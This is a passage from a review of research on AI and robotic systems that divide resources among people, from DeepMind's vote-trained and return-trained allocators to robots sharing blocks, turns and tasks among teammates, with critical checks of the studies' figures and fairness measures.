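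The network takes the four players' endowments, their contributions and the fraction of the endowment each contributed in the current round, and outputs each player's share of the fund. At every training step, a computer simulated 512 pairs of games, with one game in each pair using the network's current rule and the other using effort-relative division. The virtual players cast 2,048 votes between the two rules, and the program adjusted the network to win more of them. After 10,000 steps, the researchers froze the rule and tried it on new people, whose games became training data for the next version. They repeated this cycle until they had the rule they tested in the main experiments.

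### How real people voted

In the main test, 2,508 people first played ten rounds with equal division and no referee, then ten under each of two referees, one of which was the learned rule. They had to find out how each referee worked by playing. Each player then voted for one of the two, and the group played four more paid rounds. Each referee's chance of being used in those rounds equalled its share of the group's four votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their real preference.

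The learned rule won 66.2% of the votes against equal division, 60.8% against contribution-proportional division and 54.5% against effort-relative division. The table breaks down these results using the counts in the preprint. Its last column is for a rule trained on simulated rational players, discussed in the next part.

| Endowments | Against equal | Against contribution-proportional | Against effort-relative | Against rational-trained |
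|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 2, 2 | 56.8% | 62.2% | 43.5% | 55.4% |
| 10, 4, 4, 4 | 70.3% | 66.7% | 51.8% | 51.4% |
| 10, 6, 6, 6 | 62.8% | 58.3% | 58.2% | 66.7% |
| 10, 8, 8, 8 | 68.8% | 57.5% | 51.1% | 64.5% |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 70.7% | 59.8% | 64.5% | 48.0% |
| All | 66.2% | 60.8% | 54.5% | 57.2% |

The wins over the first two principles are solid, but the win over effort-relative division is narrower and depends on the endowments. (The five counts in that column add up to 1,768 votes, not the published total of 1,744. Using 1,768, the overall share would be 53.8%.) Koster and colleagues report a share of 47.4% under the greatest inequality and conclude that there was no reliable difference. That figure combines the two most unequal settings, where the learned rule's shares were 51.8% and 43.5%. The published test could show only that the learned rule did better, not that it did worse.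 If all votes were independent, a result as lopsided as 43.5% would arise by chance about once in eighty tries. The evidence is weaker than that because the four members of a group share the same experience, but it suggests that people prefer effort-relative division when the tail players have very little.

The virtual players' votes did not predict this pattern. Their support for the learned rule over effort-relative division stayed between 51% and 52% under every endowment, while real people's support ranged from 43.5% to 64.5%. The virtual players were still good enough to train a popular rule.

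The row with equal endowments is the most informative. When everyone has 10 coins, contribution-proportional and effort-relative division pay exactly the same, so the 59.8% and 64.5% measure the same comparison. Because no player starts richer than another, a preference for the learned rule cannot come from three poorer players voting themselves a richer one's money, and something else about the rule must have appealed to players.

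### A threshold at about half

Koster and colleagues plotted the learned rule by feeding the network every combination of contributions. The rule broadly follows effort-relative division, except that it pays almost nothing to players who gave less than about half their endowment.

A simple rule of this shape would pay players in proportion to how far their fraction exceeds one half. In the round worked above, the head player gave exactly half and would get nothing. Giving 8 coins instead would earn the head player 5.3, compared with 6.7 under effort-relative division. The biggest change is in the value of a half-hearted contribution. Under effort-relative division, the head player ends the round with nearly the same amount after giving 5 coins or 10, but under the threshold rule they end with 5 coins after giving 5 and 8.8 after giving 10. They would still end with 10 by keeping everything,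 so a threshold alone does not make giving worthwhile for a head player whose partners are this poor. This may partly explain why the learned rule had no advantage under the greatest inequality.

When endowments were equal, the rule gave generous contributors more than they would have received if the fund had been divided in proportion to contributions. Tacchetti and colleagues suggest that this helped players, who had not been told how the referee worked, learn sooner that contributing pays. Koster and colleagues interpret the threshold as a penalty for free riders, who take from a fund without paying in. They report that the rule struck a good balance between the group's total earnings and equality. Players also rated it as more transparent and predictable than equal division, even though equal division was the simplest rule in the experiment.

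In *HCMD-zero*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) removed the handwritten voting formula and the chosen opponent, either of which might have produced the threshold. They began with a random rule and had groups play two games under it. Because the rule was the same both times, any preference between the games came from differences in how people played. They fitted one model to the contributions and another to the votes, trained the rule in contests against copies of itself, and then recruited new players for the next cycle. After seven cycles and 1,656 participants, the rule had stopped improving.

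The rule had a similar threshold, although the researchers had used only about a quarter as many recorded games. The penalty grew during training. When the tail players each gave 2 of their 8 coins and the head player gave nothing, the rule paid the head player about 17% of the fund after four training cycles and 6.1% after seven. The final rule won 54.3% of the votes against effort-relative division, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Together, the two studies make it unlikely that the threshold was an accident of one voting formula. However, the same laboratory ran both studies on the same game, so they do not show that people want a threshold in other kinds of shared work.

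The follow-up also confirmed that models trained to imitate early groups predicted later groups progressively worse, because people played differently once the rule had changed. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a circular problem in which researchers need good models of people to find a good rule, but can observe how people respond to that rule only after finding it.

### Rational players and human referees as rivals

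If people simply learned to maximise their earnings, researchers would not need recordings of human play. To test this, Koster and colleagues trained a second rule with simulated rational players, who knew exactly how the referee worked and changed their contributions from round to round in whichever direction raised their own immediate return. Everything else stayed the same, including the formula for votes, which the researchers had derived from human behaviour. Because both rules used human voting data, the comparison tests whether it helps to imitate human contributions.

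Of 736 new participants, 57.2% preferred the rule trained on imitations of people. Under unequal endowments, the rule trained on rational players paid most of the fund to the tail players and neglected the head player. Real head players soon stopped contributing, which left even the tail players with less to share, though favoring them had seemed a sensible way to win three votes out of four. The advantage of human data was largest when the tail players had 6 or 8 coins, close to zero when they had 4, and absent when everyone had 10.

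The learned rule also competed against human referees. Koster and colleagues recruited 61 former players, trained them for up to an hour on virtual players, and paid them £2 for each vote they won. They gave the groups in this test endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4 because the head player then supplies much of the money while the tail players hold most of the votes. The learned rule won 62.4% of the votes according to the journal version and 63.3% according to the earlier preprint. The researchers delayed the rule's decisions to resemble human response times so that speed would not influence the result.

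The human referees were less willing than the network to give a head player a very low payout, and they gave too little extra to tail players who had contributed generously from small endowments. In general, their payouts depended less on what players had contributed. Unlike the network, they had the advantage of remembering how each player had behaved earlier. But they had practised on only a few games, and the experimenters paid them for popularity, not for doing what they thought was right. Their defeat shows that the network was better at winning votes, but not whether its divisions were fairer. Some of the referees' reluctance to leave the head player with almost nothing may have been a moral judgement.

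### Majorities and minorities

Each vote counts equally, however much the voter stands to gain or lose. If contributions in the worked round were fixed at 5, 4, 4 and 4, a rule that paid the head player nothing and each tail player about 9.1 coins would leave the tail players better off than any of the three principles would. It would win by three to one if players voted for their own earnings. In the actual game, the head player could respond by giving nothing in the next round, and the failure of the rational-trained rule shows how effective that threat was. The minority was protected because it had money the majority needed. People with nothing to withhold, such as those too ill to work, would not have that protection.

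Koster and colleagues raise the problem of a "tyranny of the majority", but argue that it is less acute because the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged in their game, as in real distributions of income. In their summary for DeepMind's website, they say that they ensured the minority was the better-endowed player, and that trading off majority and minority preferences needs more work.

The reply is reasonable for this game but does little to support the method. If three players instead had 10 coins and one had 2, and all of them contributed everything, the fund would be 51.2 coins. Effort-relative division would pay each player 12.8, whereas contribution-proportional division would pay the three richer players 16 each and the poorer one 3.2. Players who vote for their own earnings would choose the second rule by three to one, even though it cuts the poorer player's payout by three quarters.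 The main experiments included no group like this. The learned rule may therefore have favoured poorer players as much because they were the majority as because of anyone's view of fairness.

One remedy would be to change the training objective to protect some players, much as laws protect minorities from elected majorities. In the preprint, Koster and colleagues mention hard or soft constraints that protect particular groups, but they recommend none and admit that there are no straightforward solutions. Their network already had one safeguard. It treated all seats alike, so it could not learn to pay player 2 nothing just for being player 2. But its inputs included each player's endowment, and the rational-trained rule, which had the same design, used that information to neglect the head player. A constraint strong enough to prevent this would require someone to decide which groups deserve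 protection and how much, and Democratic AI was meant to keep researchers from having to make such decisions.

In *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022) object to calling the work "democratic". They see it as essentially experimental economics combined with machine learning, and argue that democracy involves much more than majority voting. They draw on three theories of democracy. For the economist Joseph Schumpeter, elections choose leaders who then govern. The political scientist Robert Dahl emphasised the organised groups through which different parts of the electorate make themselves heard. Deliberative democrats, following the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, want decisions to depend on the strength of arguments and expect people's preferences to change as they hear them. Sætra and colleagues fear that using the word loosely could help technocrats,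 and the companies with the data and computing power, to displace citizens.

Part of this dispute is about a name, which has no bearing on the experiment's results. Koster and colleagues had also written that they were offering a research method, not a form of AI government, and that elected people should decide which policies to adopt. The point about deliberation is harder to dismiss, because players had no chance to discuss the rules and nobody explained the rules to them. In a discussion, a head player might have persuaded the others that a payout of almost nothing was too harsh, or been persuaded that it was deserved. Koster and colleagues leave open whether people would have responded differently if the rule had been described to them.

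Three years later Tacchetti and colleagues, a group that includes several of the original researchers, largely accepted the criticism. They cite Sætra and colleagues and agree that training on votes captures only a limited version of democracy that overlooks deliberation, institutions and representative leadership. They suggest choosing stakeholders more carefully, using more sophisticated voting rules, and having language models help people reach agreement through discussion. A commentary in Communications of the ACM argues that one such system, which uses AI to mediate deliberation, also risks diluting democracy because it puts only parts of the underlying theories into practice. The commentary adds that AI should support the slow work of people dealing with one another, not replace it.

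## A planner trained on total returns from a common pool

An allocator can also learn from people's returns instead of their votes. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) rewarded a neural network, which they call a social planner, only for the total returns of four players. The reward did not include equality, fairness or approval. They then measured how equal the results were and asked players what they thought of the results.

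### A pool that players have to refill

The game starts with a common pool of 200 units. In each round the planner offers some of the pool to each player, who returns as much of the offer as they like and keeps the rest. Returned units grow by 40%, but the pool can never exceed 200. If R is the pool, eᵢ the offer to player i and cᵢ the amount that player returns, then

next pool = min(200, R − Σeᵢ + 1.4 × Σcᵢ)

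The game ended after 40 rounds, or earlier if the pool ran out, and players did not know the 40-round limit. The experimenters paid them only for the rounds up to a randomly chosen one, so waiting until the end to take everything was a poor strategy.

If the planner hands out the whole pool, players keep it at a constant size by returning 1/1.4, or about 71%, of what they are offered. With a full pool, they then share 57 units every round, or nearly 2,300 over the whole game. If they all keep everything in the first round, they share 200 units and the game ends. Each player still earns more in the short run by keeping more and leaving others to refill the pool.

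The preprint *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the results screen of one such round. All four players received 50 units and returned 14, 0, 0 and 28. The 42 returned units grew to 58.8, which was all that remained of the original 200.

### Free riding and poverty traps

The planner's rivals were handwritten rules that mix equal and contribution-proportional division:

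offer to player i = w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × cᵢ/C

Here cᵢ is what the player returned in the previous round and C is what all four returned. Setting w to 1 gives equal division and setting it to 0 gives contribution-proportional division. The first round is always equal. After the round above, the rules would make these offers:

| Player | Returned | Equal (w = 1) | Mixed (w = 0.5) | Contribution-proportional (w = 0) |
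|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 14.7 | 17.2 | 19.6 |
| 2 | 0 | 14.7 | 7.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 14.7 | 7.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 28 | 14.7 | 27.0 | 39.2 |

Equal division gives players 2, 3 and 4 the same next offer, even though player 4 kept 22 units and players 2 and 3 kept 50. As in the voting game, players gain by free riding, because returning an extra unit adds only 0.35 to a player's own next offer. Players return less and less, and the pool soon runs out.

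Contribution-proportional division makes returning worthwhile, but it permanently excludes anyone who returns nothing in a single round, whether from selfishness or carelessness. Players 2 and 3 get no offer, so they have nothing to return, and a return of zero brings another offer of zero. Koster and colleagues compare this to grim trigger, a game theory strategy that responds to a single betrayal by never cooperating again.

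A player can also fall into the trap while giving something every round. Suppose player 1 keeps returning 28% of each offer and player 4 returns 56%. Their offers stand at 1 to 2 after the first round, 1 to 4 after the second and 1 to 8 after the third, because the player with the smaller offer also has less to return. The game accepts returns only in whole units, so a player whose offer falls below 1 can no longer return anything. Effort-relative division would hold the ratio at 1 to 2, since it compares the fractions players return. It would not help players 2 and 3, though, because they receive nothing and return nothing, and no rule based on effort can score zero out of zero.

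### The first experiment

As in the voting study, the researchers trained virtual players on 537 recorded games and then trained the planner on the virtual players. The planner receives the size of the pool and the previous round's offers and returns. It outputs a share for each player and a share to leave in the pool. Unlike the network Koster and colleagues had trained on votes, it has a memory of the game so far.

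The researchers then recruited 640 people and assigned 40 groups of four to each rule. The table gives approximate Gini coefficients for players' total earnings.

| Rule | Total earnings | Gini | Lasted 40 rounds with at least one player | With all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | lowest | 0.1 | 5% | 5% |
| Mixed | low | 0.1 | 30% | 30% |
| Contribution-proportional | highest of the three baselines | just under 0.4 | 60% | 0% |
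| Planner | about 150% above contribution-proportional | just over 0.2 | 65% | about 36% |

The rules in the first two rows have low Gini coefficients because most of their games collapsed before anyone had earned much. The planner's lead is clearest in earnings. It kept the pool going no longer than contribution-proportional division did, and it kept about as many players active as the mixed rule. But contribution-proportional division preserved the pool by reducing the number of active players, and the pool usually collapsed under the mixed rule. The planner did better than either because it avoided both failures more often.

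### Short exclusions and equal shares in good times

The planner often stopped making offers to players who returned little, but usually for only one to five rounds, and then readmitted them with a generous offer. Under contribution-proportional division, a player's offer depends on what that player returned in the previous round. Under the planner, offers were most closely related to what players returned in the same round, which suggests that large offers were encouraging large returns. Koster and colleagues liken the pattern to generous tit-for-tat, a strategy in which a player punishes betrayal but soon forgives it.

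The planner also divided more equally when the pool was fuller. To check that pool size itself caused this, the researchers gave the planner false pool sizes in games with virtual players. When the reported size was 90% too low, the planner's offers were about as unequal as if they had been proportional to contributions. Its offers became more equal when the reported size was too high.

A network rewarded for the total probably gains from dividing the pool among several players because of how people behave. If everyone returned 71%, one player who received the whole pool would keep 57 units a round, as much as four players would together. But in the preprint's simulations, a player left alone tended to return more than the pool needed, and growth above 200 is lost. If such a player returns 160 units out of 200, they grow to 224, but the pool is capped at 200, and the player has kept 40 units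 instead of 57. With all four players active under the planner, returns were close to the ideal 71%. Equality therefore raised the total in this game, and among the planner's games that lasted to the end, those with higher earnings were also more equal.

However, when the researchers added a penalty for inequality to the reward of a later version of the planner, heavier penalties made virtual players' earnings more equal but smaller.

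### A rule short enough to explain

The planner's network is hard to interpret, so Koster and colleagues looked for a formula that would do much the same. They kept the baseline mixture but let its weight depend on the pool:

w = (R/200)^k

They tried exponents from less than 0.01 to about 150 on the virtual players, and k = 22 earned the most. With an exponent this high, the rule makes offers to players almost in proportion to their contributions until the pool is nearly full. The next table shows its offers when two players returned nothing in the last round and the other two returned equal amounts.

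| Pool | Weight on equal division | Offer to each who returned nothing | Offer to each who returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 190 | 0.32 | 15.4 | 79.6 |
| 180 | 0.10 | 4.4 | 85.6 |
| 170 | 0.03 | 1.2 | 83.8 |
| 160 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 79.7 |

A lower exponent would readmit people sooner, but with offers too small to be useful. Koster and colleagues found that the gentler versions failed for this reason.

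The rule doesn't set how long an exclusion lasts, so that depends on the players who remain. Suppose the pool is full and two players keep their entire 50 units while the other two return 71%. The pool drops to 100, and the rule excludes the first two. If the others go on returning 71%, the pool stays at 100 and the exclusion never ends. If they return 90% instead, the pool grows to 126, then 159, then 200, and everyone gets 50 again after three rounds. Counting the first round, the two who kept everything have earned about 50 units each over four rounds, and the two who rebuilt the pool about 33. All four would have earned 57 by returning 71% throughout. The rule thus relies on some players being willing to restore the pool for others who did not help.

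In a second experiment, with 40 groups of real players per rule, the simple rule and the planner both produced higher earnings than dividing the pool in proportion to contributions. Earnings under the simple rule and the planner did not differ reliably. The simple rule had the lowest Gini coefficient of the three.

### More money and lower ratings

The researchers next trained new virtual players on 990 games, many of them played under the better rules, and used these players to train a new planner. In a third experiment, 80 groups played under the new planner and 80 under the simple rule. Groups under the planner earned more in total, but groups under the simple rule divided their earnings more equally. The published test statistics imply that a randomly chosen planner group would earn more than a randomly chosen simple-rule group about 61% of the time, and would have the less equal division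 about 76% of the time.

Players also rated the allocator they had just played with. Although the planner produced higher total returns, its only training goal, players judged the simple rule fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging people to contribute, and they were more willing to play with it again.

The ratings are hard to compare because the experimenters described the two allocators differently before the game. They told one set of players that the allocator would give to everyone when the pool was large and favour those who returned most when it was small. They told the planner's players only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. A difference in understanding was therefore to be expected, and the explanation may also account for some of the difference in perceived fairness. Unlike voters in the earlier study, no player compared the two allocators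 directly. A test that explained neither rule would separate the effect of the divisions from that of the description.

Players also had some reason to complain about the divisions themselves. Earnings under the planner were less equal, and the preprint reports that the planners, unlike the simple rule, sometimes excluded players who had just returned a sizeable amount. Such an exclusion may raise the total in the long run, but it must look arbitrary to a player who has just returned that much and gets nothing.

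A reward based on total earnings cannot reflect that complaint, because it counts a unit the same whoever receives it and whatever they did before. It has advantages over votes, since nobody has to write a formula for how people vote and three players gain nothing by ganging up on the fourth. But it does not protect people who cannot contribute. Someone unable to return anything would drain the pool unless others returned more to compensate, and the planner would have little reason to make that person an offer.

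Neither allocator learned from what people thought was fair. Votes in the earlier game mostly followed players' own earnings, and here the questionnaire came only after training had finished. The ratings could in principle become part of the reward, but players would then be judging a network whose reasons nobody can tell them. Tacchetti and colleagues argue that social policies gain legitimacy by being transparent, and the preference for the simple rule fits that view. Koster and colleagues conclude that such networks should inform human policymakers rather than replace them. In this case the network was most useful for finding a rule that people could then read, although players earned slightly less under that rule.

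The planner worked even though players disliked it. In a fourth experiment, 80 groups played three games in a row under either the retrained planner or contribution-proportional division. Each game lasted at least 25 rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The experimenters told players under contribution-proportional division that the pool would last if everyone kept 29%. Those players' total earnings still fell from the first game to the third, while total earnings under the planner rose.

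### From one pool to a network of pools

Most people share resources in several overlapping groups. In *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, Oin, Zou and Wang (2026) simulated 50 individuals with an average of four connections each. Every individual is the centre of a local pool shared with their neighbours, so someone with d connections belongs to d + 1 pools. Individuals contribute to either all of their pools or none, and anyone with fewer than d + 1 units cannot contribute, which creates a poverty trap. Contributions grow by 50%, up to a limit, and the planner divides each pool among its members.

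This study used no human data. Each individual compares their payoff with a random neighbour's and copies that neighbour's strategy with a probability given by the Bradley–Terry formula, using the payoffs as scores.

Dividing the pool equally drove contributions and wealth almost to zero. Dividing it in proportion to contributions kept about half the population contributing, with a Gini coefficient near 0.65. A planner rewarded only for average wealth did much better. On networks with a few highly connected hubs, nearly everyone was contributing after 200 steps, and the Gini coefficient was about 0.3.

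Oin and colleagues helped the planner find this policy by having it imitate handwritten rules during the first half of training. When it imitated only equal division and division in proportion to contributions, none of eight training runs got more than 90% of individuals to contribute. When the researchers added a version of the 2025 simple rule, seven out of eight did.

They then approximated the planner's policy as a mixture of equal division, contribution-proportional division and leaving units with the person at the centre of the pool. Where everyone had the same number of connections, contribution-proportional division dominated, but equal division had a weight of 0.40 in the poorest neighbourhoods and only 0.04 in the next poorest. The approximation is least accurate for the poorest neighbourhoods. The 2025 rule, by contrast, gives equal division almost no weight when the pool is low.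 This difference makes sense because, in the network, a few units given early can keep someone above the threshold for contributing, while in the single pool an excluded player needed a large offer to become useful again.

Where connections were unequal, the mixture also had to depend on how many connections the person at the centre of each pool had. When that person had two connections, they kept up to 47%. Pools around people with three to six connections were divided almost entirely in proportion to contributions, while equal division had a weight of up to 0.32 in pools around hubs. This second approximation kept contributions high over 20,000 steps on new networks of all four types tested, whereas the planner's own results deteriorated on two of the types.

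The resulting inequality was close to what equal division would produce if everybody always contributed, which is a Gini coefficient of about 0.28 on networks with hubs. An allocator that divides every pool equally can still leave the population unequal, because a person with 19 connections draws from 20 pools and a person with two draws from three. Tests on simulated imitators cannot show whether people would accept the hubs' advantage, or the different rules for people with different numbers of connections.

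## Robots that divide work and materials among teammates

A robot in a team divides parts, turns and chores rather than the coins and pool units of the two economic games, and its teammates have to go on working together afterwards. Researchers in human-robot interaction have therefore studied how a division affects a team's relationships and trust as well as its output.

### Thirteen blocks for one person and seven for the other

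Jung, DiFranzo and colleagues (2018), in *Robot Assisted Tower Construction*, asked 62 pairs of people to build the tallest tower they could from 20 wooden blocks. A robot arm handed over the blocks one at a time, and only the person who received a block could place it. In 32 pairs, each person received 10 blocks. In the other 30, the person on the right received 13 and the person on the left 7.

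The experimenters told participants that the robot watched and listened to them and gave each block to whoever could best help the team at that moment. In fact, an experimenter operated the arm remotely and followed a fixed sequence.

Participants then rated their relationship with their partner on a seven-point scale, averaging 6.16 after an equal division and 5.65 after an unequal one. With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen pair from the equal group would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen pair from the unequal group about 70% of the time. Tower height did not differ reliably between the groups.

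The two groups differed in pay as well as in how the blocks were divided. Participants knew that a team bonus would be split according to the number of blocks each person placed. Before the questionnaire, the experimenters paid them 4 dollars each in the equal condition, and 6 and 2 dollars in the unequal one. The money was therefore divided more unequally than the blocks, since a proportional split would have given 5.20 dollars to the person who placed 13 of the 20 blocks. The cover story also made the number of blocks a person received seem like a judgment of their ability, and one participant believed the robot had chosen them for their gentle touch. Paying both partners the same would show how much of the effect came from the money. The analysis averaged the two ratings in each pair, so it doesn't show whether the person with 7 blocks was less satisfied than the person with 13.

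### A bandit with a minimum share

The tower robot made no decisions of its own. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates* (Claure, Chen and colleagues, 2020) presents an algorithm that decides which teammate gets a resource. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and has to try them all to find the best one, but loses money on every pull of a worse one. Here the machines are teammates, a pull is a turn with the resource, and the payout is what the person achieves with it.

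A standard bandit algorithm eventually gives nearly every turn to the best performer. Claure and colleagues guarantee each person a minimum share v of the turns. Their strict version works as follows:

1. Each person takes one turn, which gives the robot a first result for everybody.
2. The robot divides the remaining turns into blocks of 1/v turns and reserves one turn in each block for each person. If v is 25%, a block has four turns, and the robot might reserve the first for Ana and the third for Ben.
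3. For every unreserved turn, the robot calculates an index for each person and picks the person with the highest.
4. After each turn, it updates that person's average result.

The index is called an upper confidence bound:

index = average result so far + 2 × √(ln T / n)

T is the total number of turns in the task, and n is the number this person has had. The second term is large for someone who has had few turns, so the robot keeps testing people whose ability is still uncertain. If v is 50% and there are two people, every turn is reserved, so nothing the robot learns can affect the division.

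A second version uses chance instead of a schedule. With K people, the robot picks the person with the highest index with probability 1 − Kv, and otherwise picks anyone at random. That person's expected share is then 1 − Kv + v, and everyone else's is v. But this guarantees the minimum share v only on average, so an unlucky person may wait a long time.

Claure and colleagues prove that the output a robot loses while learning which teammate performs best grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of turns. The proof compares the robot with one that already knows the best performer and observes the same minimum share of turns for each teammate, so it leaves out the output lost to the minimum itself. That loss grows in proportion to the number of turns. If Ana scores 10 points a turn and Ben scores 6, each turn given to Ben to meet the minimum loses 4 points, even when the robot already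 knows Ana is better.

| Minimum share | Ana's turns | Ben's turns | Team score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 0 | 600 | 0% |
| 25% | 45 | 15 | 540 | 10% |
| 33% | 40 | 20 | 520 | 13% |
| 50% | 30 | 30 | 480 | 20% |

Each turn that goes to Ben lowers the team's total by 4 points. In a larger team, the average loss per turn is v times the sum of the differences between the best performer's score and each teammate's. The totals in the table hold only if Ben scores 6 however rarely he plays. If long waits made him careless, the advantage of the 25% minimum over an equal division would shrink, but his score under that minimum would have to fall from 6 to 2 for the two totals to be equal.

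### Trust and scores in shared Tetris

Claure and colleagues tested the strict version on 282 people who played Tetris online in pairs. Each game had 30 turns of seven pieces, and the program, which the players knew as a robot, decided who controlled the pieces in each turn. The minimum share was 25%, 33% or 50%. After the game, the researchers labeled the better performer the strong player and the other the weak player.

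Weak players trusted the system more with a 33% minimum than with a 25% minimum. They also trusted it more with 50% than with 25%, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance. This evidence is thin, and the F statistic printed for the overall comparison corresponds to a p-value of about 0.045, not the 0.025 printed beside it. Fairness ratings did not differ reliably between the three minimums. But within the 25% condition, weak players rated the fairness of their own share 3.97 out of 7, while strong players rated theirs 4.82. One player thought it made sense for the more competent partner to get more turns, but felt it was unfair for the same reason.

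The researchers found no significant difference in the team's score between higher and lower minimums, though they had expected higher minimums to reduce it. The median score was higher with higher minimums. Weak players tended to score less per turn when their guaranteed share was smaller, perhaps because they made less effort.

A 30-turn game gives this algorithm little time to favour anybody, so the test was mild. If results range from 0 to 1, the second term of the index is still 0.95 for a player who has had 15 turns. The better player's average would have to be about 0.34 higher to sustain a split of 20 turns to 10. In pilot games, the algorithm divided the pieces similarly with no minimum and with a 25% minimum, so the researchers did not include a no-minimum condition. The study therefore does not show what a team gains or loses when a robot gives nearly everything to its best player.

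Claure, Kim and colleagues (2023) varied the shares directly in a later experiment with 232 players, reported in *The social consequences of Machine Allocation Behavior*. They gave players fewer turns than their partner, the same number or more, and presented the allocator as either a human or an AI system. Players who received fewer turns felt less close to their partner and to the allocator, performed worse and thought the division less fair. They saw the allocator much the same way whether they believed it was a person or a machine.

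This time, Bowyer reports in *AI in Tetris Game Alters Player Perception and Performance*, equal turns led to a lower average score than unequal ones. Claure's explanation there is that the team benefits when a strong player gets most of the blocks, and that someone who gets 90% of them also improves with practice. The bandit algorithm treats each person's ability as fixed, but both experiments suggest that the division changes how well people play. A robot that favours whoever starts better may therefore widen the difference in ability that it is measuring.

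### How judgements change during a game

The studies so far asked people about fairness once, at the end. *Dynamic Fairness Perceptions in Human-Robot Interaction* (Claure, Candon and colleagues, 2024) instead asked 40 participants about several moments in the same game. Each participant played Space Invaders against a robot called Shutter, while a second robot, Nao, could help either side by shooting alien ships for it.

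Each participant played three two-minute games. In the first, Nao divided its help equally. In one of the other two, it helped only one side during the first minute and both sides equally during the second, and in the other it reversed this order. Half of the participants received the extra help themselves, and for the other half Shutter received it. After each game, participants watched a recording that stopped at three points. At each stop, they rated the fairness of Nao's support so far from 1 to 5. They then rated the whole game.

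| One-sided help | After 5 seconds | After 60 seconds | After 119 seconds | Whole game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the first minute | 2.88 | 1.92 | 2.22 | 1.60 |
| In the second minute | 2.82 | 3.28 | 1.82 | 1.63 |

In the equal game, ratings did not change reliably, and the game as a whole was rated 3.48. In the other two games, ratings dropped once the one-sided help began. A minute of equal help afterwards raised them only from 1.92 to 2.22, which was not a reliable recovery.

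The order of fair and unfair treatment made no difference to the overall rating, although Claure and colleagues had expected late unfairness to do more harm because people remember recent events better. One reason may be that one side received about three quarters of the help in both games. When the unfairness came first, Nao stopped favouring that side in the second minute but did not make up for the earlier imbalance. People may also have remembered the first minute easily because they had just watched the recording. The experiment does not show whether a robot could repair its reputation by compensating the person it had neglected.

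Participants who received the extra help also gave low ratings. Their momentary ratings did not differ reliably from those of people who lost out, and their overall ratings were only somewhat higher (2.45 versus 1.96). But they explained the robot's behaviour differently. Bias came up in 11% of the coded comments when the participant benefited, compared with 23% when Shutter did.

The researchers then tried to predict the momentary judgements with Robert Folger and Russell Cropanzano's theory from organisational psychology. In this theory, people consider an event unfair when it leaves them worse off (reduced welfare), when whoever caused it could have acted differently (conduct), and when it violates a moral norm (moral transgression). At each stop, participants said whether Nao had reduced their chances, whether it had feasible alternatives and how socially appropriate its decisions were.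 The researchers turned each answer into a yes or no and checked which combinations matched a fairness rating below 3. For this analysis, they used data only from the 20 participants who had seen Shutter benefit.

| Predict "unfair" if the participant reports | Share of unfair moments found | Share of predictions that were right | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced welfare | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Conduct | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
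| Moral transgression | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Welfare and transgression | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| All three | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.78 |

F1 combines the two preceding columns into one score, with a maximum of 1. Requiring all three conditions produced almost no false alarms but missed a third of the moments people found unfair. Conduct added little because most participants thought throughout that the robot had alternatives.

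These scores are of limited use to a robot because the predictors are answers that the same person gave at the same moment, which a robot can get only by asking repeatedly. In the equal game, where unfairness was less obvious, no single predictor scored above 0.62. The work shows which aspects of a situation are associated with a feeling of unfairness, but a robot would still have to estimate those aspects from what happens in the game.

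### Watching a team and working in one

A robot could also calculate fairness from the work itself. In *Unfair! Perceptions of Fairness in Human-Robot Teams*, Chang, Trafton and colleagues tested two such metrics on 95 people who watched an animation of a restaurant team. Chris was best at moving boxes, Pat was best at cutting flowers, and a robot called Poli could do everything equally well. All three completed six tasks.

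Equality of capability compares how much of their best work each person got to do:

(Chris's boxes / all boxes) − (Pat's flowers / all flowers)

If each does the same fraction, the result is 0. If Poli moves half the boxes while Pat cuts all the flowers, the result is −0.5. Equality of time compares how long the robot works on the same task as each person. Observers' ratings followed both metrics. On a seven-point scale, they rated the division of capabilities 5.61 when the metric was balanced and 4.14 when it was not.

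Raters did not judge the two kinds of fairness independently, however. When Poli spent all its shared time with Chris, the fairness rating for capabilities fell from 5.55 to 4.11, nearly as much as when the capabilities were out of balance. A robot can therefore balance one quantity and still get a poor fairness rating for it because of something its metric omits.

The metric also depends on whether work is a burden or an opportunity. The researchers thought Pat was the one treated unfairly, because Pat had contributed more, but one observer thought Poli had denied Chris the chance to do what he was good at.

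People took that second view again when they worked in a team themselves. Chang, Baraka and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams*, had participants decorate cookies in a virtual bakery for eight rounds of up to 30 seconds. In each round, a simulated robot gave the participant and a teammate either easy cookies with whole letters or hard ones that they had to fill in square by square, with one type for each of them. The teammate was a program, but participants believed it was a person they had met. The researchers measured participants' speed beforehand and asked them which decorations they liked.

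The first fair algorithm was designed to give teammates work they were equally capable of and liked equally. The simulation predicted a fairness rating of 7 out of 7, but the six participants gave it an average of 3.33. An algorithm that optimised only for output was rated lower, at 2.67, although teams completed more cookies with it, averaging 24.55 compared with 19.23.

Chang and colleagues concluded that the more capable teammates wanted more of the work they were best at, whereas the metric reduced their share of it to balance the team. Another weakness is that the formula averages the differences in capability and preference before taking the absolute value, so opposite inequalities cancel. Suppose both teammates score 0.9 for ability at letters and 0.1 at squares, and their preferences are the reverse. If Ana always decorates letters and Ben always decorates squares, Ana never gets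 the task she prefers and Ben never gets the one he is good at. But the difference is 0.8 in capability and −0.8 in preference, which average to zero, so the metric rates the split as perfectly fair.

### Fair-equity and the Fair-Efficient Algorithm

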